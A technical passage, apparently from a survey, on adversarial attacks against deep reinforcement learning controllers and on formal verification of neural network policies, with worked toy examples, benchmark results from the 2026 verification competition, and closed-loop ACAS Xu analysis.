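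Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, also attacked only when the policy was confident, but their objective was the highest probability of any other action minus the probability of the original action, both at the altered observation. For a policy that always takes the most probable action, this difference is positive exactly when the observation has crossed a decision boundary and the action changes. By contrast, a measure of overall change in the probabilities can be large when the action stays the same, as when 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.99 and 0.01, and tiny when the action changes, as when 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.49 and 0.51.

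One attack uses only the policy's inputs and outputs and changes a few pixels per frame. A genetic algorithm keeps the best of ten candidate perturbations, combines and mutates them, and stops when the objective turns positive or after 400 evaluations. In Breakout, changing one pixel in about six of the roughly 535 frames of a game reduced the average score of a DQN policy from 224 to 13.7. But the chosen pixel could take any brightness, so this result is little evidence about the margin in the max norm, which allows only small changes but to every pixel.

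The two studies disagree about whether better policies are harder to attack. Lin and colleagues suggested that they might be, because A3C policies resisted their attack better than DQN policies in most games. Qu and colleagues found that a policy trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, scored higher than a DQN policy on Space Invaders without an attack, but its score fell faster under attack. A policy's return without an attack is therefore a poor guide to its robustness.

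Tekgul and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, record a run and keep the states where the policy strongly prefers some actions over others. At each of these states, they use the earlier distance estimate, h/‖∇h‖, to find the nearest boundary and step towards it until the action changes. They add these steps into a single perturbation, capped at the budget, and apply it to every frame. With a max-norm budget of 0.01, it removed up to 100% of the return in Breakout, Freeway and Pong. During the search, they also track the share of recorded states whose action changes. A tester can report this share to measure how many important states lie near a boundary in the same direction.

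### Adversaries that learn

All of these attackers choose their current attack without planning later ones. For a fixed policy, an attacker who does plan ahead faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The state is the true state, the action is to choose a false observation within the budget, and the reward is the negative of the victim's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an adversary in this way and reports that it is significantly stronger than many earlier attacks. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) trains a network that turns each observation into a perturbation, so an attack takes only one pass through that network per step.

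Images make this training difficult because the adversary must choose a change for every input, and an Atari policy has 28,224 inputs. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which direction to push the policy's action probabilities. In Pong, this direction has only six entries, one per action. The actor then uses ordinary optimisation to find an observation within the budget that pushes the policy that way. According to the paper, this is generally more efficient than learning the whole perturbation, and the best possible attack is still among those it can represent. Training may not find that attack, so a learned adversary also gives only a lower bound on the controller's weakness.

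The steering example shows why an adversary needs to plan and why learning to plan can fail. With 20 steps left at y = 0.02, the vehicle clears the wall whichever side it chooses. A critic that assumes correct observations from then on gives both actions the same value, so an attack based on it has no reason to interfere. A planning adversary would interfere, because it could reverse the next choice too. But if it starts by trying random errors, it will almost never reverse 15 choices in a row, so it will have practically no collisions to learn from. The crude attack that changes the action whenever it can does cause a collision. On Walker2d, however, that attack was almost useless and the attack with a critic did severe damage, so a tester needs several kinds of attack.

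### When gradients give false reassurance

Gradient attacks can fail on a controller that is easy to disturb. As shown earlier, neither FGSM nor its iterated form finds an error that changes the action in the clipped controller's outer regions, because the gradient there is zero. At x = 1.5, both leave the action at −1, but an error of −1 in x would change it to −0.5.

Random errors expose the problem, since a quarter of them change the action at this state if the budget is 1. A gradient attack that does less damage than random errors of the same size has failed, and its result is no evidence of robustness. Gradient attacks may often fail in this way on policies that mostly use their extreme actions, like many of those that Seyde and colleagues trained. If the network's output passes through a separate limiter, the attacker can use the gradient of the output before the limit. This doesn't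 help with the clipped controller, because its limit is part of the network itself.

A gradient can also be nonzero and point the wrong way. Suppose that the flawed controller is at 3.44 and the budget is 0.1. The gap between the scores of −1 and +1 rises with the observation, so an attacker following the gradient lowers the observation. PGD moves to 3.34, where the action is still −1. The faulty band lies in the other direction. An observation of 3.525 would make the controller choose +1 and send the state past 5, from where it cannot recover.

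One remedy is to restart PGD from random points within the budget. In the clipped controller, the gradient leads to 0.5 from any start below 1. In the flawed controller, the gradient leads into the band from any start between 3.51 and 3.54. These starts make up 15% of the range the attacker can reach, while the band covers 5%. The steps must be shorter than the band's width of 0.01, or PGD may jump over the band.

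Another remedy is to search across facets with the line sweep described earlier, which finds every change of action along a line. The table gives each method's chance of finding a changed action.

| Method | Clipped controller at 1.5, budget 1 | Flawed controller at 3.44, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 0 |
| PGD from the true observation | 0 | 0 |
| 20 random errors | 99.7% | 64% |
| PGD from 20 random starts | 99.7% | 96% |
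| Line sweep across the budget | 100% | 100% |

With one input, a single line covers everything the attacker can reach, but with many inputs it covers almost none of it. Restarts also become less reliable, because if a flaw's catchment spans the same 15% of the range in each of five inputs, a random start lands in it only about once in 13,000 tries. If the network is small enough, the tester can instead list every linear region within the budget, as Vincent and Schwager's algorithm does. For a larger network, the tester can sweep lines from the observation to many random points on the edge of the budget and start PGD from each facet where the gain changes a lot.

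An attacker without access to the network can estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly in both directions and comparing the results. Xiao and colleagues note that this takes two evaluations per input, or 56,448 for the four Atari frames. To save evaluations, they test a random sample of pixels first, then the pixels around those with the largest effect. Larger changes can also reach past a flat region. At x = 1.5 in the clipped controller, the exact gradient is zero, but changing x by 0.6 in each direction gives actions of −0.9 at 0.9 and −1 at 2.1, so the estimated slope is not zero.

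### Attacks that build up through the loop

Errors that are harmless one at a time can build up if the attacker times them to suit the loop. Suppose that the clipped controller reacts twice as strongly, with u = −2x between the same limits, and controls the same plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u. In its middle region, the closed loop is

x⁺ = −0.8x − 2δ.

Without errors, the state shrinks by a fifth and changes sign at each step. A constant error of 0.04 moves the state to only −0.044, and random errors of up to 0.04 produce a typical deviation of 0.077. But if the attacker changes the sign of the error at every step, matching the state's own sign changes, the state builds up to 0.4. The observation never leaves the middle region, so this attack does not involve a boundary.

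Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, attack a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. They replace the policy with a linear approximation and calculate how strongly an error at each step would affect the pole's angle at a chosen final step. The attack then applies the largest allowed error at every step, with the sign that increases the final angle. This would be the worst possible sequence if the control loop were linear, but it only approximates the worst case for the network because it ignores the difference between the policy and its linear approximation.

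They applied the attack to the measured angle only, with errors of up to 0.07 degrees. In a simulation of one million steps with random errors, about five and a half hours of simulated time, the angle never deviated by more than 0.073 degrees. The attack, which lasted 2,500 steps, made it deviate by 0.44 degrees, six times as much. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack excites the loop's resonance, the rhythm at which its own oscillations grow most easily, and that random errors usually do not. They warn that someone looking only at the random simulation might conclude that larger deviations have a probability of about one in a million. The attack demonstrates a weakness of the closed loop, but it does not show that the policy's boundaries cause it. (Wang and colleagues also compute a certificate that limits the deviation from above.)

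### Attacks that switch the gain

Boundaries can add another kind of build-up when the rules on either side have different gains. Let the state have two entries, p and q, and suppose that the controller can put the closed loop into one of two modes, each of which multiplies the state by a matrix:

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Each mode is stable by itself. In mode A, for example, the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.125), and then shrinks towards zero. Alternating the two modes is unstable. Starting from (1, 0.236), mode B gives (0.5, 2.12), and mode A then gives (4.49, 1.06), about 4.5 times the original state. Ten steps multiply it by about 1,800. Even when a coin toss picks the mode at each step, the state typically grows by about 30% per step. Testing each mode separately therefore cannot establish that the controller is stable.

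How much an attacker can exploit this depends on what makes the controller switch. If it uses A when |p| is at least |q| and B otherwise, the loop is stable without errors. To trigger the wrong mode, the attacker needs a max-norm error of 0.38 at (1, 0.236) and 0.81 at (0.5, 2.12). The required error grows in proportion to the state, but the attacker's budget is fixed. With a budget of 0.1, growth along this route stops when the larger entry of the state reaches about 0.55, because the state is then too far from the switching surface. In general, the attacker can choose the gain only while the state is within ε of the surface.

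The danger is much greater if the controller selects the mode from a separate measurement, such as speed, that stays close to its threshold, because the attacker can then choose the mode at every step, however large p and q become. A tester should therefore look for measurements that select a gain, check how long each stays within ε of its threshold, and multiply the matrices in the worst order to see how much the state could grow in that time.

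These two modes cannot lie on opposite sides of a facet of a continuous ReLU policy. Both modes would have to give the same next state everywhere on the facet, so A − B would have to send every direction along the facet to zero. But A − B is [[0, 2], [−2, 0]], which sends no direction to zero. Either the modes meet at a decision boundary, or a narrow strip of other regions separates them. Other modes that are unstable in combination can still share a facet where the gain changes less abruptly, so continuity alone does not rule out this attack.

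### Searching for the edge of recovery

Some failures depend on where a run starts, even when every observation is correct. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at its target. For the clipped controller, this is the range between −5 and 5. In *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) use a gradient attack on the starting state to search for the edge of a system's region of attraction.

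1. Choose a radius r and a number of steps T.
2. Use PGD to find the start within distance r of the target that leaves the state farthest from the target after T steps. Repeat from several random starts and keep the worst result.
3. If even that state ends within a small tolerance of the target, try a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one. Halve the remaining interval each time until it is narrow enough.

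A larger T locates the edge more accurately but flattens the gradient. For the clipped controller with a tolerance of 0.1, T = 20 gives an edge at 4.86, because starts closer to 5 recover too slowly to finish in time, while T = 40 gives 4.996. But if a start at 4 shifts slightly, the state after 20 steps shifts by only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of that amount, and the state after 40 steps by far less. Havens and colleagues observe the same trade-off.

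The method suits controllers that work from camera images, because the attacker searches over the physical state instead of the pixels. For a pendulum, the search covers two numbers instead of 42,336, so computing the gradient takes only a few extra simulated runs. In another test, on systems with known regions of attraction, the method handled 1,000 state variables in less than four hours on a laptop. However, it can overestimate regions of attraction. For a pole on a cart, its estimates included starting states from which the controller fails. PGD may have missed the worst starting state, or T and the tolerance may have been poorly chosen.

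An edge found in this way may be unrelated to the policy's decision boundaries. To check, a tester can start one run just inside the edge and another just outside, and compare the actions. If the actions differ at the first step and that difference makes the runs separate, the edge lies on a decision boundary. In the clipped controller, runs from 4.99 and 5.01 receive the same action, −1, for 33 steps, by which time they are 8 apart, so the plant's dynamics separated them without any change of rule.

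### Attacks through the surroundings

An attacker who cannot alter the sensor data may still be able to change what the sensors detect. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tests this in simulated robot contests, where the attacker controls the victim's opponent. Because the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can train the opponent to beat it by reinforcement learning, using less than 3% as many training steps as the victim.

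In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A trained adversary playing the blocker won 86% of the time, although it never stood up, while a normal opponent won 47%. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so an unfamiliar opponent isn't enough to make the runner fail. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of the time, so the adversary wins through what the runner observes, not by physically blocking it. They also showed that the adversary produces unusual activity inside the runner's network, but did not measure how close the runner's observations were to a decision boundary.

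Attacks can also change the objects in a scene. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, attack policies for a simulated cooking game by placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, before the game begins. They use the policy's gradient along recorded runs to estimate how much each change would lower the probability of the original actions, then combine the changes with the largest estimated effect. These attacks significantly reduced the trained policies' rewards. But adding an object is not a small change to the observation, so the gradient may be a poor guide to its effect. The estimate also doesn't show at which step the action changes or which boundary is crossed.

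A search through scenarios can also find failures that no controller could avoid. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with actions between −1 and 1, cannot recover from a start at 5.5. An attack that minimises reward would report that start and miss the band near 3.525, where the flawed controller fails and the clipped one recovers. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) avoids this by maximising regret, the gap between the controller's reward and that of the best of several established methods under the same conditions. Regret is zero at 5.5 and large at 3.525.

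Hè and colleagues tested learned controllers for video streaming, internet congestion and load balancing, and found conditions in which each performed 43% to 64% worse than the best alternative. These gaps were 1.57 to 6 times as large as those found by the strongest competing searches. They did not use PGD on the observations because it can produce combinations that no real network could generate, such as a fully used link with massive losses but no congestion. The same objection applies to any controller whose measurements depend on one another, including a robot that measures both its position and its speed. An attack on such a controller overstates its weakness unless the false observations preserve those dependencies or the attacker can falsify each sensor separately.

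Their method comes closer to locating failures than the other attacks through the surroundings, because it compares the failing controller's choices with those of the successful alternative at each step. The comparison identifies the states where the controller acted wrongly, which fall into a few recurring patterns, such as the load balancer sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. The method does not measure how far those states are from a decision boundary, but a tester can find out with a line sweep from each one to a nearby state where the controller chooses correctly. If the action changes only at the far end, the error covers a whole region, and an attacker doesn't need to alter the observation to make the controller fail there.

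## Verifying the controller's action at a single step

Verification proves that no observation within the budget can cause a violation of a stated property, which a failed attack cannot show. Such a proof is called a certificate. The simplest certificates cover a single step. They bound the actions that the controller can choose over a given set of observations, but not the effect of those actions on the plant.

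### What a tester can ask for

If the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, a tester can check whether it chooses the same action for every observation within ε of the true one. No policy with a decision boundary passes this test everywhere, because a state within ε of the boundary always has an allowed observation on the other side. With ε = 0.1, the two-action controller fails at every state between −0.1 and 0.1. The useful measure is therefore the share of visited states that pass. On a run that starts at 0.5, the two-action controller passes at 18 of the first 20 states and fails at 0.032 and −0.022.

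The share of states that pass does not prove a controller good or bad. Both failures are harmless, since the plant recovers easily from a wrong action near zero. The flawed controller, which has a fatal band near 3.52, also passes at 18 of 20 states, because this run never comes near the band. A state can also pass when the action is wrong. At 3.525, every observation within 0.004 makes the flawed controller choose +1, so the state passes at that budget even though the action ends the run.

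For a continuous action, the tester can check whether any allowed error moves the action by more than the tolerance τ. Some policies pass this test everywhere, such as the clipped controller when ε and τ are both 0.1.

The tester can also specify in advance the correct action for a whole set of observations, as in the "clear of conflict" rule for the ACAS Xu networks. For the flawed controller, the rule could require −1 for every observation from 1 to 5. This test exposes the band even if no recorded run enters it. But the tester must know the right action, and people often train a policy because they don't know it.

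Everett writes all of these questions as one optimisation problem, minimising a number c over all inputs in the set, where c is computed from the network's output. The tester defines c to be positive exactly when the property holds, so a positive minimum proves the property for the whole set. To check that the action stays the same, the tester sets c to the score of the original action minus the score of a rival action, and solves the problem once for each rival.

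### Exact answers, and why they can be slow

Over a given set of inputs, some units are always on and others are always off. The rest are undecided, and only these make the problem difficult. For example, the clipped controller u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) has one undecided unit when the true observation is 1 and the budget is 0.5, so that x can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The first unit is always on, while the second is off below x = 1 and on above it. The action u is −x when the second unit is off and −1 when it is on, so its exact range is −1 to −0.5.

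An exact verifier can leave this case distinction to a standard solver. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l, which is negative, and m, which is positive. The verifier introduces a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and requires the unit's output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ m·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These conditions force y to be 0 when d is 0 and to equal z when d is 1. All other parts of the network are linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program with one binary choice per undecided unit. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. Solvers rule out many of them in groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

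Given the on/off pattern of the ReLUs at a violation, the network reduces to a single affine function, and one linear program can confirm the violation. Finding a violation can be hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The network takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, and the quantity a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these outputs zero is a solution to the puzzle. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle, along with many other problems for which decades of work have found no fast method.

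This is a worst-case statement, and verifiers often do far better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. One benchmark encodes 100 random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, as networks. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

### Bounding the output

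Bound propagation avoids the case distinction by calculating limits that are guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide. Its simplest form, interval propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. In the clipped controller, with x from 0.5 to 1.5, the first unit outputs between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The resulting limits on u are 1 − 2.5 + 0 = −1.5 and 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.

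The interval from −1.5 to 0 is three times as wide as the true one because interval propagation does not account for both units receiving the same x. The value −1.5 combines the first unit's output at x = 1.5 with an output that the second unit produces only when x is 1 or less. Interval propagation therefore cannot prove that the action stays below −0.4, although this is true.

Linear relaxation bounds each undecided unit's output between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network, so the bounds on u remain functions of x. The second unit's z = x − 1 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so its output is at most 0.5(z + 0.5). Substituting this gives u ≤ −0.5x − 0.25, which is at most −0.5, the exact upper limit. The output is also at least a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives u ≥ −x and a lower limit of −1.5, no better than before. A slope of 1 gives u ≥ −x + x − 1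 = −1, which is exact. Because the limit depends on the slope, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, optimises the slopes by gradient ascent.

The best straight lines always give the exact range when there is one input and one undecided unit, but they usually don't when there are more undecided units, because the relaxation treats each unit separately.

### Splitting the problem

Suppose the spike in the flawed controller had weights of 400, 800 and 400 instead of 700, 1400 and 700. It would then lower the score of action −1 by at most 6, too little to change the action. Over observations from 3.4 to 3.6, the gap between the scores of −1 and +1 would never fall below 1.05, its value at 3.525. But all three spike units are undecided over this range, and the best straight-line bounds on each unit prove only that the gap is at least −30.45. This bound is loose because the three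 units' contributions nearly cancel, and bounding each unit separately loses the cancellation.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem and bounding each part. If the verifier splits on the second spike unit, it gets one problem for x below 3.525 and one for x above. In the lower half, the second and third units are off and only the first is undecided. In the upper half, the first two are on and only the third is undecided. Straight-line bounds now give a gap of at least 1.05 in each half. Since this is positive, the proof is complete after one split, although three undecided units could in principle have eight on/off patterns.

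The same calculation also finds counterexamples. In the previous section, PGD started at 3.44 with a budget of 0.1 and moved away from the flawed controller's faulty band. The relaxed problem for the same observations reaches its minimum at 3.525, and running the controller there is enough to show that it chooses +1.

A verifier can split the input set instead of the units. Everett describes a simulation-guided version that first samples outputs of the network, then refines only the parts of the input set whose output limits extend beyond the sampled range. For the clipped controller, samples of the action would fill the range from −1 to −0.5. Interval propagation gives the same range for x from 0.5 to 1, so the verifier does not split this half further. For x from 1 to 1.5 it gives −1.5 to −0.5, so the verifier splits this half again.

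That second half shows why small margins take more computation to verify. On a cell of width w above x = 1, interval propagation gives a lower limit of −1 − w. Proving that the action stays above −1.1 therefore takes just over 5 cells, above −1.01 just over 50, and above −1.001 just over 500. As with a grid, the number of cells multiplies with each added input, so splitting the input set is practical only with few inputs. PyRAT, another tool in the competition, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

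Linear relaxation avoids this problem but has a similar one. When z ranges from l to m, the two lines that bound an undecided unit's output can be as far apart as −lm/(m − l), or 0.25 in the clipped controller. Later weights multiply these errors, and the errors of different units add up. The verifier can prove the property only when the total error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds. Each facet that cuts through the input set adds an undecided unit, so a larger ε increases both the number and the size of the errors.

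Most verification time goes to states whose margin is close to ε. If the margin is much larger, the first bounds usually suffice, and if it is much smaller, an attack usually finds a counterexample. In between, the smallest gap over the input set is close to zero, and the verifier may split until its time runs out. A tester should count these timeouts separately from passes and failures. Ladner and colleagues give figures for an image classifier trained to be easier to verify. With changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of 10,000 test images and timed out on 6.6%, so the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

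### Walking outward to the nearest boundary

All of these methods give a yes-or-no result for one value of ε. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, instead compute the margin, the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary. The margin formula for one linear region is reliable only up to the nearest facet, and Lee and colleagues calculate the distance to that facet. Jordan and colleagues' algorithm, GeoCert, continues past it. Like Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, GeoCert crosses one facet at a time, but it always crosses the nearest facet first.

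The search relies on a result, proved in the same paper, that linear regions fit together face to face, like tiles whose edges match exactly. Each facet therefore has at most one region on its far side.

1. List the facets of the region that contains the observation, together with any decision boundary inside that region, and sort them by their distance from the observation.
2. Take the nearest entry off the list. If it is a decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the margin.
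3. If it is a facet, cross it, add the facets and decision boundaries of the new region to the list, and return to step 2.

At an observation of 3.4 in the flawed controller, the first list contains the facet at 3.51, which is 0.11 away, and the decision boundary at 0, which is 3.4 away. GeoCert crosses the facet and finds a decision boundary at 3.52, 0.12 away, and another facet at 3.525. The boundary at 3.52 is now the nearest entry, so the margin is 0.12. The linearised estimate from an earlier section was 3.4.

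Computing each distance requires solving a small linear program for the max norm or a quadratic program for the Euclidean norm. The distance of the nearest entry is always a proven lower limit on the margin, so a tester can stop early with a certificate. Jordan and colleagues shorten the search by using a limit L on how quickly the gap between scores can fall. If the gap at a facet is g, the decision boundary is at least g/L beyond it, so GeoCert can postpone that facet. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the margin before the search begins. At 3.4 in the flawed controller, this limit is 6.8/702, or about 0.01. It is valid but 12 times smaller than the true margin, because the steepest slope of the spike sets L for the whole network.

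GeoCert was tested on 128 images, using networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. The table compares the average time, in seconds, that GeoCert and mixed-integer programming took to find the exact margin.

| Network and norm | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|
| 70 units, max norm | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 40 units, max norm | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 70 units, Euclidean norm | 4.8 | 4.0 |
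| 40 units, Euclidean norm | 21.9 | 5.8 |

GeoCert was slower than mixed-integer programming in every case, and it took longer on the network with fewer units. Its running time depends on how many regions lie closer than the nearest decision boundary, which the number of units does not determine. On a network with 60 units, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had found a larger lower bound on the distance to the boundary for every image, for example 2.25 against 2.0. Part of that advantage comes from the test setup, because Jordan and colleagues tested mixed-integer programming only at distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

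GeoCert, which computes exact margins, found adversarial examples that were on average 31.6% closer than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow but strong optimisation-based method. A tester who takes the size of the smallest successful attack as the margin may therefore overstate it considerably, even on a tiny network.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

The verification competition is the best public evidence on size and speed, because the organisers run all tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding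 assistant, came second with 3,108.

Four benchmarks in the main track concern controllers. ACAS Xu consists of collision-avoidance networks. The networks in cersyve combine a policy for a standard control task with a model of the plant and a safety condition, and those in LSNC-ReLU do something similar for a simulated quadrotor. LinearizeNN tests whether a controller steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images stays close to a simpler linear model. The last column gives the tasks solved by SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then bound propagation without splitting.

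| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Tasks | Tools that solved all | Solved without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 3 | 92 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 9 | 15 |

Splitting makes a large difference. In cersyve, SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six true properties. The best tools proved each of those properties in about one to three seconds.

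The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275, but only the top two tools solved more than 9 of its 80 tasks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The LSNC-ReLU tasks cover whole rings of states around the target rather than a small neighbourhood of one observation, which probably leaves many more units undecided.

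For small controllers, speed is no longer the main obstacle. In the original experiments, each ACAS Xu property took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to complete a proof and a third of a second to find a counterexample. At two seconds per state, a tester could check a recorded run of 1,000 steps in about half an hour. Some cases are still hard. One ACAS Xu proof took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, and eight of the 13 tools failed to complete it within the 116-second limit.

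A smaller second track added an adaptive cruise control benchmark and two further benchmarks based on ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN solved all 150 of their tasks.

None of the controller benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires the action to stay the same throughout a small neighbourhood of each visited state. The evidence on that property comes from image classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved 177 of 200 tasks on a network with 9,408 inputs and 3.6 million parameters. The benchmark leaves out images that simple bound propagation can certify, which makes it harder than a random sample. But the network was trained with bound propagation, which makes it easier to verify than an ordinary policy. An Atari policy has three times as many inputs and is normally trained without bound propagation, so this result is weak evidence that a tester could certify one.

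LinearizeNN reduces the number of inputs by attaching an image generator to the controller, as Vincent and Schwager did. The combined network takes four inputs, the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. As with Vincent and Schwager's method, the proofs do not cover images that an attacker has altered.

### When the proof and the running program disagree

Verification tools make errors, so a certificate can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the main track. Agate had 955, due in large part to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

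The organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore includes tasks with counterexamples that its designers hid from methods such as PGD. SuperSimple's PGD search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. On another benchmark, for image classifiers with a more complex architecture, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. This benchmark's designers had removed the tasks with known counterexamples, so the organisers cannot tell whether ACT's results are right. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its results on this one.

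A correct proof can still fail to cover the program that runs on the controller. Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. Suppose that a policy has two scores,

score of −1 = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 and score of +1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic the first score is x, so the policy chooses −1 for every observation from 2 to 3, with a gap of at least 1 between the scores. But many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart near 100 million. The computer therefore rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, subtracts 100,000,000 to get a score of 0, and chooses +1. The certificate, which is correct for the exact formula, is wrong about the program's action at every observation in this range.

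Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers that cancel, so rounding usually matters only very close to a decision boundary, where verification is hardest. Ladner and colleagues explain that the result for a counterexample very close to a boundary can depend on the software version, the order of operations and the processor. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must obey the limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against a proof.

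Verification tools still sometimes disagree. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which had 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. Each of those two tools must therefore have found a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved, yet no tool lost points. The disagreement probably comes from a property that holds or fails by less than 0.0001.

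A tester can guard against rounding by proving that the gap is large enough to absorb the error, not just positive. If the largest possible rounding error in the scores is 0.0001, a proof that the gap is always at least 0.001 is enough. Some tools account for rounding automatically. PyRAT's developers say that its limits remain valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors. The tester should also verify the network in the number format that the controller will use. Rounding a policy's weights to 8 bits to save memory produces a different function, with slightly shifted facets and decision boundaries, so a certificate for the original does not carry over.

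## Verifying the controller together with the system it steers

To prove that a run is safe, a verifier has to analyze the controller and the plant together, because a single-step certificate limits the controller's action but leaves out the plant's response. Suppose the clipped controller steers the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from a true state of 5.5. A verifier can easily prove that the controller applies −1, the best permitted action, for every observation within 4 of that state, yet the state still grows without bound. Conversely, the two-action controller fails the single-step test whenever the state is within ε of zero, but with ε = 0.1 no sequence of errors can push a run that starts at zero beyond 1.12, as a calculation below shows.

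### Collisions between aircraft that follow verified advice

Most work on the ACAS Xu networks checks single-step properties, such as the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network could obey this rule yet advise left and right turns in alternate seconds, so that the aircraft flies almost straight into the other one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop.

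The designers of ACAS Xu computed a large table of advice for every situation, then trained 45 networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the storage space. Every second, the system measures the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and both speeds. The system's previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network it uses. The network advises either no turn or a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

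Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the measurements are perfect, and the aircraft using the system follows all advice exactly and immediately. A run starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. It ends in a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation.

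Bounding the output of 45 networks over more than a hundred steps would be very difficult, so Bak and Tran changed the controller. They used state quantisation, which rounds the state before passing it to the network, at first to cells 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Every state in a cell then leads to the same advice, so running the network once per cell gives that advice exactly, whatever the network's size or type.

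They then searched backwards from the collisions.

1. Divide all possible collisions into sets by position, speeds, heading, last advice and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. The first attempt had 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the motion is linear once the advice is fixed.
3. List the cells that the earlier set touches and run the networks on them. Discard every cell where the network would have given different advice.
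4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If none remain, that collision cannot happen. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet out, some run from a legitimate start ends in a collision.

The same search is easy to do by hand for the flawed controller, where failure means passing 5. The only states below 5 that lead past it in one step are in the faulty band, from about 3.52 to 3.53. The plant enters this band only from states between 3.767 and 3.775, enters those only from states between 3.972 and 3.979, and so on towards 5, with each band a sixth narrower than the last. Together the bands make up the 0.6% of starts that fail, and the search finds them all.

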